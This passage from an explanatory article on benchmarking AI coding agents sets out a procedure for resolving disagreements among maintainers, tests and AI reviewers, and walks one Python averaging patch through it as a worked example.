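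Shen and colleagues tried to avoid this bias by rechecking all 90 labels against written rules. They changed eight patches from wrong to correct and three from correct to wrong. But they did this after the reviews had been submitted, and no outside person confirmed the new labels.

Gerek and colleagues used no human labels. An AI agent explores the repository as it stood before the change and writes a rubric, then a second model reads each patch and marks which criteria it meets. The researchers compared the resulting scores with test outcomes for 7,291 patches from fifteen systems. When one patch for a task passed the tests and another failed, the passing patch scored higher about 83% of the time.

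But this makes the tests the reference standard, with all the flaws OpenAI found in them, so improving the rubric could even lower its measured accuracy. In one Django task, the goal was to stop Django from adding default sorting fields when it groups database results. A patch that passed the tests also removed fields that a programmer had explicitly asked to sort by. One of the rubric's criteria correctly covered this regression, but the patch's low score of 8% still counts as a disagreement with the tests. Other criteria lowered the score more, and some of them wrongly required the original patch's approach.

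The judge was also sometimes inconsistent. Four patches to another Django task made the same one-line change, but the judge scored three of them at 76% and the fourth at 24%.

Having people revise a rubric may help. Gerek and colleagues cite work by Shi and colleagues in which an AI judge agreed more with human raters when both used a rubric that developers had revised. But some of that agreement must come from sharing the rubric.

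Asking a narrower question also reduces noise in the labels. McAleese and colleagues found that people comparing critiques agreed with each other more when they had a description of a known bug to look for.

### A procedure for disagreements

Maintainers' judgment matters most when the issue doesn't address a question and running the code can't settle it. They know the project's goals and will have to maintain the result. In CRBugBench, human reviewers also had an advantage over AI on maintainability problems. The benchmark probably understates that advantage, because it filtered out comments on style, naming and restructuring.

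The following steps let tests settle what tests can settle and leave the rest to the maintainers:

1. Save each verdict and its reasons before any reviewer sees another's.
2. Split the objections into separate claims, and hide whether a person, a test or an AI made each one.
3. For a claim that the code doesn't work, ask for a failing test or a reproduction: an input, the output, and the reason the output is wrong. Run it on the old code, the new patch and the golden patch.
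4. Check whether the issue, the documentation or the software's existing behaviour requires a different output. Ask the same about the benchmark's own failed tests.
5. Return matters of taste, and any behaviour that the project hasn't specified, to the maintainers.
6. Record the resolved verdict beside the original ones without replacing them.

Asking for a reproduction of the defect is realistic, since 216 of the 232 rejections in Shen and colleagues' study included one. Running it on the golden patch, the project's own fix, would expose false alarms like the 18 in which that fix had the same defect. Such a defect may be worth reporting to the project, but it shouldn't count against the agent unless fixing it was part of the issue.

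Some real faults, such as security holes and errors that depend on timing, are hard to reproduce, so failing to reproduce a fault doesn't prove that the code is sound. The researcher should ask a specialist and, if the question stays open, report the agent's score with and without the patch.

The researcher should also put a random sample of the unanimous verdicts through the same steps. If 195 of 300 patches get unanimous verdicts and two of the 20 sampled are wrong, the estimate is about 20 wrong verdicts among the 195. The 95% interval runs from about 5 to 60, so a larger sample would be worth the effort.

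### One patch through the procedure

Suppose the third agent from the averaging example, which decided that an empty list has no average, submitted this:

```python
def average(values):
    if len(values) == 0:
        raise ValueError("cannot average an empty list")
    total = 0
    count = 0
    for value in values:
        total += value
        count += 1
    return total / count
```

The agent added the `if` line and the `raise` line. The patch fails the benchmark's test, which expects zero for an empty list. A maintainer reads the patch and accepts it, but an AI reviewer rejects it and makes three claims.

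| Claim | Source | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An empty list should give zero | Benchmark test | Read the issue and documentation, then ask the maintainers | Neither text specifies a result, and the maintainers would take either |
| The function now crashes on a generator | AI reviewer | Average a generator that supplies 2 and 4 | The old code and the golden patch return 3; the new patch crashes |
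| A list of zeros now raises the error | AI reviewer | Run `average([0, 0])` | It returns 0, so the claim is false |
| The patch should use the library's helper for empty input | AI reviewer | Ask the maintainers | They would prefer it but wouldn't block the patch |

A generator supplies values one at a time and has no length, so `len(values)` fails on it. The library's own reporting code passes generators to this function, so the patch breaks something that used to work, and the resolved verdict is to reject it.

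The maintainer's original acceptance stays recorded as a false acceptance. If the researcher replaced it with the resolved verdict, the panel would appear to have caught the bug, and its false acceptance rate would look too low. The patch should have failed the benchmark, but it failed for an invalid reason, so the failure isn't evidence that the test is fair. The AI reviewer was right to reject the patch, although only one of its three claims justified rejecting it.

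The reason for the verdict matters if a developer trains an agent on it. An agent that learns only that the patch was bad might conclude that it should have returned zero. To fix the fault, it needs to remove the check on `len(values)` and raise the error after the loop if `count` is zero. The maintainers would then accept the patch, but the benchmark would still fail it.
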